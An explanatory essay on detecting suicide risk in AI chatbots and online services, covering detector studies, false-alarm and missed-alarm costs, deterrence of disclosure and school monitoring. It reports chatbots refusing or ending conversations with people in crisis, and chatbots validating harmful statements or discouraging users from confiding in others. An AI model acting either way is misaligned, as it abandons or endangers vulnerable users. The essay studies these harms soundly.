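Giving the detector all the hints at once might help it catch those that build up. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (2026), using 12 fictional conversations of five user messages each. In four, the user became openly suicidal. In another four, the user gave only hints, or combined warning signs with a denial. In the last four, the user expressed severe distress without any suicidal thoughts.

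In July and August 2026, the researchers ran each conversation in three ways on ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. In the first, they sent each message alone in a new chat. In the second, they put all the user's messages so far in a single prompt, with an instruction to consider everything. In the third, they held a normal conversation, with the model's own replies in between.

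| | Each message alone | All messages gathered | Normal conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly recognised risk in the last three messages of a risky conversation | 47 of 72 (65%) | 61 of 72 (85%) | 51 of 72 (71%) |
| Recommended suitable help in time | 10 of 24 (42%) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Wrongly recognised suicide risk in a distressed user | 7 of 60 (12%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

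The normal conversations gave the models the same user messages as the gathered prompts, but the models did only slightly better than with each message alone, so having the history was evidently not enough for them to use it well. Gathering the messages helped most early on. By the third message, which contained the first real warning sign, the models had recommended suitable help in 11 of 24 gathered cases and in 1 of 24 normal conversations.

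The averages hide large differences between the assistants. When the messages were gathered into one prompt instead of sent in a normal conversation, Doubao responded suitably in seven more of the eight risky conversations and Gemini in three more, but ChatGPT in one fewer. With eight conversations per model, only Doubao's difference is clearly more than chance. The gathered prompt also told the model to consider everything, so the effect of gathering the messages can't be separated from the effect of that instruction. A service could use both in a separate detector that reads only the user's messages, without changing the chat itself.

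Compared with a normal conversation, gathering caught about 14 more of every 100 risky messages but also wrongly flagged about 3 more of every 100 distressed ones. At those rates, gathering would add more false alarms than correct ones on a service with more than about four distressed messages for every risky one. This estimate is rough because the false alarms come from only four conversations. It also applies to severely distressed users, while ordinary requests for recipes or spreadsheet help should cause far fewer errors.

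Repeated checking adds false alarms in another way. Suppose a detector rereads the conversation after each of 200 user messages and has a 1% chance of a false alarm every time. If these errors were independent, a harmless conversation would have an 87% chance of setting off at least one:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

In practice the errors cluster because the detector repeatedly processes the same ambiguous remark, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a tiny error rate per message can add up to a large one over a whole conversation.

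Context can also remove false alarms, as when a later message reveals that the guitar's owner is moving to Lisbon. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* argues that assessors should look at where a conversation is heading. A person may start by describing self-harm as the only way to stop their thoughts and gradually name alternatives. A filter that reads one message at a time could raise an alarm throughout, even though the conversation is improving. The person may still need help, but probably not an interruption just as they start to consider other ways of coping.

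### Searching a user's history and contacts

Some hints are scattered over weeks. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* looked for them in the posts of 1,000 Reddit users. Half had posted in r/SuicideWatch, and the other half had never taken part in a mental health forum. For the first group, the model used only posts from before their first one in r/SuicideWatch. Two psychologists read the histories of 150 of these users and found nothing explicitly suicidal in 87% of them and only vague or indirect distress in the other 13%.

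The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to tell the two groups apart. They also mapped who had commented on whose posts, up to three steps from each user, and picked the ten most prominent people in that network.

| What the model read | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own posts | 85% | 84% | 0.84 |
| The ten contacts' posts only | 74% | 92% | 0.82 |
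| The user's posts and the contacts' posts | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| All of these, plus comments by and to the user | 56% | 75% | 0.64 |

Adding the contacts' posts helped, but adding every comment as well made the model much worse. The researchers think the comments diluted the useful signs. Collecting more of a user's data therefore does not guarantee better detection, even if a company says it needs all of it for safety.

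The task was also easier than a real service's task. Nobody in the comparison group had ever used a mental health forum, so the model may partly have learned to spot people who talk about their mental health, or whose contacts do. A harder test would include depressed users who never became suicidal.

The even split between the groups also raises precision. If 10 users in 1,000 were true cases, a model with the best row's sensitivity and false alarm rate would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. On average, users posted in r/SuicideWatch within a day and a half of their last post elsewhere, so an alarm that depended on that last post would give little warning.

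This remedy intrudes on privacy more than any other in this section. An alarm about one person would depend on the words of ten others, some of whom may never have exchanged a message with that person. Samaritans closed Radar after people objected to it, even though it only matched phrases in tweets from people a subscriber already followed.

Legal duties to detect distress can conflict with health privacy laws. Hanson notes that nearly a dozen US states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm. Oregon's law extends to a user's intent, which an operator may have to infer from indirect signs. But laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act treat an algorithm's conclusion about someone's mental state as health data and restrict what companies may do with it. A detector that catches hints, rather than only explicit statements, has to generate sensitive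 information beyond what users chose to say about themselves, and it will often be wrong.

A service can limit how much it relies on earlier conversations. OpenAI uses some context across conversations, and *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a cautious version of this in Sona, a mental health chatbot. When a conversation ends, a language model reads the full transcript and summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but the summaries cannot trigger an alert without supporting evidence in the current conversation.

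The rule prevents a bad week in March from triggering alerts in May. But it can also miss someone whose hints are too faint in any single conversation, and because it waits until the end of the conversation, the user may have left by the time the alert arrives.

### Asking the user

Asking directly is often the quickest way to find out why someone gave away a possession such as a guitar. Under Sona's instructions, the chatbot should ask a direct question about safety when indirect signs occur together, including hopelessness, feeling like a burden, giving away possessions and sudden calm after depression. Because the instructions require a combination of signs, most people who are only getting rid of things they don't need won't be asked.

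Current assistants could ask direct questions more often. In Liu and colleagues' normal conversations, the models asked a direct and suitable question in 27 of the 48 replies where one was appropriate. Gathering the user's messages raised that number to 35.

A question is a mild response to a false alarm, and the answer may settle the matter without anyone searching months of old messages. But a user who only wanted a list of passwords may find the question intrusive, and someone who fears the consequences of disclosure may become more guarded. If an assistant asks too readily, people may also learn to answer "no" without thinking, as many do with cookie notices.

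Denials are the larger difficulty. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. A change that large in under a day suggests that many were less willing to tell a caller than an app, though some may have felt better by then.

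Some people in distress deny it when asked, which is a problem for any service that checks its alarms by phone. If staff record every denial as a false alarm, they will underestimate the detector's precision. If engineers then use those records as training labels, they will train the next version to ignore some of the signs that correctly indicated distress.

Many alarms will never be confirmed or ruled out. In the second phase of the Sona study, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety completed the first screening. Over the next 30 days, the system raised 284 alerts about 172 people, and 50 of the alerts came from conversations. Clinicians tried to contact people within about 12 minutes on average but reached only 73 of the 172. The other 99 should be recorded as unknown, since a missed call is weak evidence of whether someone was suicidal.

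When a user denies being in distress, a service could lower the urgency of the alarm but keep it open for a few days in case further signs appear. This would give some people who are hiding their thoughts a second chance of getting help. It would also keep people who told the truth under closer watch, so the service should at least tell its users that it does this.

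## What a missed alarm costs

When a detector misses someone, that person loses whatever the alarm would have brought, such as a helpline number, a clinician's call or an earlier place in a queue. The cost of a miss is therefore a difference:

cost of a miss = expected harm without the alarm − expected harm with it

The harm from a missed alarm depends as much on what a response would have achieved as on the danger the person was in. Suppose 4 of every 100 people whom a detector should flag will attempt suicide if nobody responds. If a response would prevent one of those four attempts, missing all 100 people leads to one additional attempt. If it would prevent none, missing them leads to no additional attempts, although they are in just as much danger.

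### Notices and referrals

The mildest response is a helpline notice above search results. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, looked for effects of these notices in suicide-related searches from four places. Google showed notices in all four, but Bing did not show them in Hong Kong or Taiwan, which allows a rough comparison. In Taiwan, 80.1% of Bing users and 75.5% of Google users later made another suicide-related search. In Hong Kong, 69.6% of Bing users and 75.0% of Google users did. Chance could easily explain both differences.

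The paper concludes that notices do no harm and that any benefit to search behaviour is small. The data are too limited to support either conclusion firmly, since the Hong Kong percentages appear to come from only about 50 people. The most important outcome is whether people call the number in the notice, and search logs may not record those calls.

Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues did count calls in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023). For 16 days in 2019, they paid Google to show an advert for the US helpline beside suicide-related searches. Google showed it 16,505 times, which led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, about one call for every 163 showings. Each call cost $13.57, which is cheap if the caller would not otherwise have phoned. But they had no comparison group for the calls, and some callers might instead have used the free notice that Google probably showed above the advert.

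Two randomised trials tested whether a little persuasion makes people more likely to use a referral. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran one on Koko, a peer-support app (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, 2019). Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues tested a similar idea on the website of the Dutch national helpline (*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, 2024).

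| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, according to a learned detector or moderators | 1,222 visitors with severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact the helpline |
| Comparison group | Got a list of crisis services | Got general advice |
| Test group | Got the same list, and short replies to common fears if they were unlikely to use it | Got advice that addressed their own reason for not calling |
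| Outcome | Said hours later that they had used a crisis service | Pressed a link to the helpline |
| Result, comparison group | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| Result, test group | 48.9% | 33.1% |

Koko's gain of nine percentage points comes from the 41% of participants who answered the follow-up question. If everyone else is counted as not having used a service, the rates are 16.1% without the extra messages and 20.5% with them, a gain of about four points. Koko's detector had a sensitivity of 64%, so it missed about a third of the posts that signalled a crisis. For every 100 people it missed, the extra messages might have led another four to nine to report using a crisis service. The loss from not seeing the list at all is unknown, because both groups saw it.

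The answers may also be unreliable. Among participants who had told Koko they were not in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues, one of whom co-founded Koko, suggest that some of these people really were in crisis. That may be right, but some may also have pressed "yes" without contacting anyone.

The Dutch trial recorded whether people used the link and found no increase among those who got the tailored advice. They did rate themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, but such intentions deserve only modest weight. On Koko, nearly a third of the people who had said they were "very likely" to use a service later reported that they had not.

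The last page of the Dutch trial offered two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and that choice may have done more than any of the advice. The trial was not designed to test this, but it may be the more useful finding. About a third of each group pressed the helpline link, even though the researchers had left out the people keenest to call. Fewer than 10% of people who take the helpline's ordinary self-test go on to its contact page. Volunteers who finish a study may also be unusually willing to press a button, but a service could easily test the effect of the choice by randomly varying the page.

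### Handing the case to a person

A referral relies on someone who may be exhausted or frightened to contact the service. Among the Koko users who were unlikely to use the listed services, 53% said they just wanted to chat and 43% did not want anyone to call the police. Saltz and Leibowicz also report that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, argues in Chatterjee's article that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained person, and that AI tools do not do this.

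Many people can drop out even in a direct handover, where the service makes the first contact itself. In the first phase of the Sona chatbot study, clinicians phoned within about 11 minutes on average but reached only 25 of the 81 people who had reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. In the second phase, they also sent text messages but still reached fewer than half of the people flagged. Fifteen people completed a safety plan, which sets out what to do and whom to contact if suicidal thoughts return.

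Glasner and colleagues found that 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians called but never reached in the first phase kept talking to the chatbot afterwards. The chatbot could have offered them a text conversation with a clinician during those chats, which might suit people who don't answer calls from unknown numbers.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the handover worked better than the helpline details that participants also received. In the second phase, 44 of the 73 people reached were already getting mental health care, so a missed alarm would not have left them without professional help. It could still have mattered if their therapist did not know they were suicidal.

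Alarms can also fail because the staff who receive them do nothing. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two kinds of alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Their model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt from diagnoses, medications and other records, and marked 596 of 7,732 visits as high risk. A pop-up window interrupted the clinician in about half of these visits, chosen at random, while in the rest the warning was only an icon in the patient's summary.

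Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of those with an icon. They may have carried out fewer assessments than that, because patients' notes recorded one in only 22% of the pop-up visits. That was still well above the 8% the researchers found for similar patients in the same clinics a year earlier.

The same model produced both kinds of alert, so its sensitivity cannot explain the difference. If staff follow up true and false alarms equally often, a detector with 90% sensitivity and the icon's 4% follow-up rate would lead to action in fewer than 4 of every 100 true cases. A detector with 60% sensitivity and the pop-up's 42% follow-up rate would lead to action in about 25. If staff overlook a clinic's alerts, the clinic should fix the alerts before paying for a better model.

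### Attempts and deaths

All the results so far concern clicks, calls, contacts or assessments. These matter only if they lead to fewer attempts and deaths, or at least less suffering, and the evidence that they do is much weaker.

Walsh and colleagues found no recorded suicide attempts within 30 days in either group, so their trial could not show whether the pop-ups prevented any. They had not designed it to do so. Their model's average risk estimate of a little over 3% implied about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk for these patients, or attempts occurred that the hospital did not record.

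A trial would have to be very large to show whether responding to flagged people prevents suicide attempts. Suppose 1% of flagged people attempt suicide within a month and a good response reduces this to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Koko trial had follow-up answers from 652 people in total.

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026) reviewed nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and all nine found less suicidal distress after the call. Several compared distress before and after the call, but people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later without calling. The callers had also chosen to call, and a helpline may do less for someone who contacts it reluctantly because of an alarm.

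Recent US data come closer to measuring deaths. In July 2022 the national lifeline replaced its ten-digit number with 988 and expanded its services. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes an analysis that used earlier trends to project 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 by the end of 2024. The actual number was 11% lower, at 35,529. Deaths were 18% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls grew most (146% overall) and 11% below it in the ten where they grew least (24%).

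The larger drop in states with more calls is what we would expect if the helpline saves lives. England made no comparable change and had no similar drop. But in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, the policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer points out that states with more calls may also have invested more in other prevention.

The state figures suggest that the extra calls explain only part of the drop. If deaths fell in a straight line as calls grew, a state with no growth in calls would still have had about 9% fewer deaths than projected. This is a crude calculation from two groups of states, but it means that other causes, or a projection that was too high, could explain much of the drop. The analysis also covers the helpline as a whole and doesn't measure how many callers came because of a notice or referral.

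Even when an alarm leads to treatment, the treatment may not work. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* (2025) found that none of the treatments tested in the recent large randomised trials it reviewed had reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts on average. However, one of them, a mobile app, appeared to help young people who had recently made an attempt. A treatment with no average effect can therefore still help the people in most danger, whom it is especially important for a detector not to miss.

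### When an assistant does not see the danger

When a search engine fails to detect that a user is suicidal, it doesn't show a crisis notice. An assistant that makes the same mistake also writes a reply, which can itself do harm. If someone asks for help making a letter to their children "sound less sad", an assistant that has overlooked earlier signs of danger may polish a farewell note. If the user says their family would cope without them, it might agree, to be supportive.

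If an alarm changes what the assistant writes, it could prevent replies like these even if helplines helped no one. A missed alarm can therefore harm the user in two ways, through the lost help and through the assistant's reply. Trials of notices and referrals measure only the effect of the lost help.

Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old woman from the previous section, died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. Months after Rottenberg's death, her best friend found the conversations on her laptop. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, shared nearly 1,800 pages of them with NPR. Chatterjee reports that ChatGPT recommended the 988 lifeline, but that it is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted it.

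ChatGPT offered her a referral, but nobody who could have intervened learned of the danger. A more sensitive detector that led only to the same referral might have changed nothing, so her death can't be attributed simply to a missed alarm.

Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. It may have, since someone who feels heard by a chatbot has less reason to start a painful conversation with a parent. But the log cannot show whom Rottenberg would have told if she had never used ChatGPT. Many people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists before chatbots existed.

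Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue. Other families have sued AI companies after relatives died by suicide following long interactions with chatbots, alleging that the chatbots led to the deaths or supported them. The allegations mainly concern harm from the replies, which is a more serious accusation than failing to show a helpline number. A complete log can show what a chatbot wrote, but not, on its own, whether the person would have lived if the replies had been different.

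Counting such deaths won't settle the question either. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people. Some of them would die by suicide even if the conversations had no effect, and others, who don't appear in lawsuits, may be alive because of a conversation.

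### The argument that only misses count

A death is irreversible, while most false alarms are a nuisance, so it is reasonable to accept a great many false alarms to prevent a suicide. If one helpline notice in 100,000 prevented a death, showing the other 99,999 would be well worth it, and none of the studies above could have detected so small an effect. False alarms still matter, though, and some misses may have to be accepted.

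A service that tolerated no misses would have to flag every message. Its staff would have no way to tell whom to contact first, and people in danger would wait behind everyone else. When a service has limited staff, enough false alarms will leave some people without help even though the detector flagged them.

The argument also assumes that alarms help. A dismissible notice burdens users so little that weak evidence is enough to justify showing it, but the weak evidence also means that missing one may do little harm. More forceful responses could do more good but could also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that an AI system that cuts off a conversation when it could have helped may be abandoning the user in a crisis. If an alarm triggers a response like that, the user may be better off when the system misses the crisis than when it detects it.

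A less obvious assumption is that false alarms do not change what people disclose later. Suppose a service lowers its threshold, which catches 2 more people in crisis but adds false alarms about 500 others. If those false alarms lead 3 of the 500 to hide a real crisis they would otherwise have disclosed later, the service will find fewer people in the long run than it did before. The seriousness of suicide does not justify the lower threshold in this case, because either threshold misses people in danger.

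## What a false alarm or a blocked conversation costs

Whether a false alarm discourages someone from seeking help later depends mostly on what happens after it. Someone who has police come to their door has much more reason to keep quiet next time than someone who sees a helpline number they didn't need.

The table orders seven common responses by what they usually cost someone who was in no danger.

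| Response | Usual cost | Who else finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question | A moment of awkwardness | Nobody |
| A crisis banner | A glance, or a click to dismiss it | Nobody |
| A scripted refusal | The help the person came for, and often some embarrassment | Nobody |
| An ended conversation | The same, plus the chance to explain | Nobody |
| A message to a parent or other contact | Privacy, and perhaps a difficult conversation | The contact |
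| A police visit | Fright, and some risk of arrest or injury | Police, family and perhaps neighbours |
| Involuntary admission | Liberty, and in some countries a hospital bill | Hospital staff, family and perhaps a school or employer |

The order of the question and the banner could be reversed, since a user can ignore a banner but has to answer a question. The harm from a false alarm increases most with the message to a contact, because from that step on other people act on the alarm and the user can't undo it by closing a window.

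Which response does more harm can also differ from person to person. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that school monitoring may force LGBTQ+ students to reveal their identity to carers or staff. For a gay teenager with hostile parents, a message home could do more harm than a short visit from a considerate police officer.

The harm from police visits is hard to estimate because the outcomes vary so much. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* lists arrests, injuries and shootings among the results of police involvement in mental health crises, but it covers emergency calls in general and gives no rate for visits prompted by a detector. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that forced rescue is especially fraught for minority groups who face more police violence.

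Even giving someone a helpline number can lead to a police visit. Counsellors at 988, the US crisis line, must start an emergency intervention if they judge a caller to be at imminent risk and gentler options have failed. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can do this without the caller's consent, although this is infrequent. Some users therefore see being given the number as a threat.

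### The deterrence argument

Critics of sensitive detectors argue that heavy responses teach people to hide the very thoughts a detector is looking for. The argument has four steps:

1. People learn what triggers the response.
2. Many of them fear or dislike it.
3. They then disclose less, or go elsewhere.
4. They end up worse off.

Surveys have measured the fear and dislike fairly well. The evidence that people learn the trigger words and then hold back comes mostly from their own accounts, and the claim that they end up worse off is an inference.

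People can learn what sets off an automated system. Instagram users, for example, invented new spellings for restricted tags. There is less evidence on whether people learn to hide suicidal thoughts in the same way. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* analysed about 90 TikTok videos, 31 of which treated disclosure as something that gets punished. Nine described a hospital stay after an honest answer. Viewers can learn from such videos without having had a bad experience themselves. But dramatic stories spread well on TikTok, so the videos don't show how often honesty leads to a hospital stay.

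Many people seem to have only a vague idea of the rules, but the rules can still deter them from speaking openly. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student living away from home was very hesitant to be honest with a university counsellor, partly because they didn't know the state's reporting laws. Someone that unsure may keep quiet about thoughts that would never have led to any intervention.

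Explaining the rules in advance might reduce this problem. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat military-affiliated clients say they tell clients when they would recommend hospitalization, and that suicidal thoughts alone don't necessarily lead to it. The clinicians found this valuable, but that doesn't show that their clients disclosed more. A chatbot company could just as easily tell its users when it would notify a trusted contact.

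#### How many people fear or dislike the response

Aubel and colleagues cite a national survey by the research organisation Pew in which about two in five US adults worried that contacting 988 might lead to a police response, a forced hospital stay, a bill they couldn't pay or other people finding out.

But fear doesn't always stop people from calling. In Aubel and colleagues' own survey of 3,531 Californian adults, 71.5% said they would be somewhat or very likely to contact 988 in a crisis. If both figures applied to the same population, at least one adult in nine would be worried but willing to call. The Californian question also covered calling about someone else, which probably raised the 71.5% figure.

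Another survey they cite found that people with serious psychological distress were a little less likely than people with no distress to say they would be "very likely" to use 988 (22% against 26%). But 6% of those with serious distress had already used it for themselves, against 0.2% of those with none, so people in distress evidently do not avoid the service altogether.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 21.3% said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to look after him if she were hospitalized.

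That is a practical reason to stay silent, and assuring people that hospital is safe would not address it. But three times as many participants (62.4%) said they did not want to burden or worry someone, and only 5.9% gave a reason related to distrust or fear of the care system as their most important one. Fear of the consequences explains only a small part of why these people turned to chatbots.

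In the same survey, 97.9% of participants whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support approved. Another passage in the paper puts outright approval of referrals and several other popular behaviours at 72% to 87%. A large majority approved on either figure, which is good evidence against assuming that users resent referrals.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three replies kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or handed the person over to someone else. Participants with no recent suicidal thoughts ranked the resources and handovers an average of 1.30 places higher than the replies that kept the conversation going. The gap was 0.54 places among those with recent suicidal thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of risk.

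The people at highest risk were therefore close to indifferent between the two kinds of reply, rather than opposed to referrals. Participants were most divided over an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% of all participants ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Making this connection optional could suit both groups.

#### Whether people disclose less or go elsewhere

The most direct evidence comes from a study of psychotherapy clients cited in *When the clinician becomes the manager*. Of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts, 70% said they feared the practical consequences, chiefly involuntary admission, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. People don't always predict their own behaviour well, but a fear this common probably has some effect on it.

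Young people give similar reasons. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% of participants said they had not told a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts because they doubted the professional would keep it confidential. That percentage seems to include participants who did disclose in the total, so the share is probably higher among those who did not. Others gave reasons unrelated to how anyone would respond, such as expecting the thoughts to go away (15.6%).

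Some people disclose their suicidal thoughts but understate them. *I just held it to myself* reports interviews with people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or after a birth. One told a therapist about the thoughts but not the intent or the plan. Another, who had no plan, played down her thoughts of self-harm because she feared being committed to hospital.

This is a problem for any service that grades severity and saves its strongest response for the top grade. Clinicians and detectors use intent and plans to tell the grades apart, which are the details a frightened person has most reason to leave out. *A qualitative analysis of suicidal psychiatric inpatients views and expectations* suggests that some hospital patients may also pretend their suicidal thoughts have stopped so that staff will discharge them.

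There is less evidence that people go elsewhere. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used language models for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after a series of refusals. Another was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing". He thought the advice was easier to accept because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

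One of the professionals said that after she has had to report clients' suicidal intent, they may decide to tell her nothing more because, as she put it, "I don't want you to call the police again." She added that a therapist can often repair the relationship, but doubted that an AI system could.

Most of this evidence concerns people who could call the police or arrange an admission, which a chatbot that shows a banner cannot do. There is reasonably good evidence that the prospect of a police visit or involuntary admission deters people from disclosing, but only weak evidence that banners and questions do. None of these studies compared what people disclosed before and after a false alarm, so they can't be used to estimate how many true cases go undisclosed because of a given number of false alarms.

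#### Whether they end up worse off

The effect of deterring someone from confiding in a chatbot depends heavily on who, if anyone, they talk to instead. They may be better off if they phone a sister, but probably not if they stop confiding in anyone.

No detector can catch suicidal thoughts that a person hides from a service. As with any other miss, the harm is the loss of whatever a response would have achieved. Evidence that notices and referrals prevent suicide attempts is weak, which lowers the estimated harm of a miss and therefore also of deterring people from disclosing. A critic who argues that referrals are useless can't consistently argue that driving people away from them does great harm.

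The critic could reply that people lose the conversation as well as the referral. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. After talking to the AI, 60% took a positive step, such as using a coping skill, seeking professional care or talking to a friend or relative. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated with the repeated advice to call and went to sleep.

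These results suggest that a conversation can do some good even when a referral fails, but they come from a selected group. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and 79% of the respondents were satisfied with the AI conversation they described. Only four had turned to AI with active suicidal thoughts. Some of the others would have used a coping skill or called a therapist anyway.

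People who leave a cautious assistant might also end up with a worse one. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 54% of participants had experienced at least one of three harmful behaviours from a chatbot: normalising something harmful, discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. The share was 66.7% among those with active suicidal thoughts. But the survey did not establish whether any of them had come to that chatbot because another had turned them away, and the deterrence argument depends on that link.

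### When an assistant withdraws from someone in danger

An unnecessary police visit is a cost of false alarms. A blocked conversation can also harm the people whom the detector flagged correctly.

Suppose 100 people disclose suicidal thoughts to an assistant and its detector flags 90 of them. The assistant gives each of the 90 a helpline number and ends the conversation, and 5 of them call. The detector's sensitivity is 90%, but 85 people have lost the conversation they were having and got no other help, while the 10 people the detector missed can keep talking.

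Users describe blocked conversations as rejection. In interviews by Tang and colleagues, one user felt ashamed when a model told her she had raised something inappropriate, and another felt he was losing a friend. A clinician thought that a crisis number alone could feel as if the AI were hanging up. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes calling this kind of harm "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that it could increase the risk of physical harm. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often it happens.

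The ratings in Tang and colleagues' survey were less extreme. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, 32 users gave a set of refusals an average of 3.64 and 21 professionals gave them 4.07, both close to the midpoint. Participants also rated the long-term effects (4.07) as better than the short-term ones (3.49), which fits the user who was angry at first and grateful later. The researchers took the examples from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so typical refusals may be less harmful than these.

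#### Fewer invitations as the signs of risk increase

An assistant can withdraw from a conversation without refusing anything. Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested this in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, using OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025. That July, 43 mental health professionals and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message and in an order that differed between clients. The participants then labelled the model's 829 replies.

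Only 14% of the replies invited the user to keep talking about the problem, and invitations became rarer as signs of risk accumulated. When the user disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance on the first turn.

The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, and it acknowledged the risk more often as the conversation went on. Judd and colleagues worry that a user would still experience the missing invitation as stigma or dismissal. Their worry is reasonable, because many people turn to a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them. But the study measured only the model's replies, not how people in distress reacted to them.

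The design also leaves the cause of the decline unclear, because every message both added a risk factor and made the conversation longer. A comparison with seven harmless messages would have helped separate the two effects. A user with seven risk factors gets the same result either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix it.

#### What current chatbots do when a user declines help

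OLMo-2-32b does not represent the chatbots of late 2026 well. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. After a refusal, 14 of the 17 offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies.

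At one extreme, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, but it offered to continue the conversation in only 0.7% of those replies and asked about the user's safety in 2.0%. At the other, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, but it offered to continue and asked about safety every time. It also returned to the recommendation in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject.

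Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistently a chatbot should urge outside help. Repeating the same advice ten times is unlikely to help someone who fears the police, but dropping it after one refusal may leave the chatbot as that person's only support. Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked why the user was reluctant, though this seems an obvious thing to try. The researchers tested the models through a developer interface, so consumer apps with extra filters may block more conversations than these results suggest.

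Most of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed supported referring users to human care, because they considered a model's replies too unpredictable in a crisis. This unpredictability is a strong reason to recommend human help, but a weaker reason to end the conversation before a human has taken over. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider directly connects the patient to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

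An assistant can refuse a dangerous request without withdrawing from the conversation. For example, it can decline to polish a farewell note and, in the same reply, ask the person what has happened today.

### School monitoring

Schools use some of the strongest responses in the table on children who often did not choose to use the detector. The Lawrence, Kansas, school district is the best-documented example because it briefly ran two systems at once.

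When the Lawrence school district introduced Gaggle, it kept its old keyword filter running too. Over the first few weeks, the filter produced 546,572 detections, about 1,340 for each of Gaggle's 408, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. A district spokesperson said a large majority of the filter's detections were false because it could not determine context.

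Reading the filter's detections at ten seconds each would have taken about 1,500 hours. A list that long is of little use for finding a student in crisis, even if the student is on it.

Gaggle was easier to work with, but the comparison does not show that it found more students in danger, because neither system's count includes the students it missed. Both systems also screened for problems other than suicide risk.

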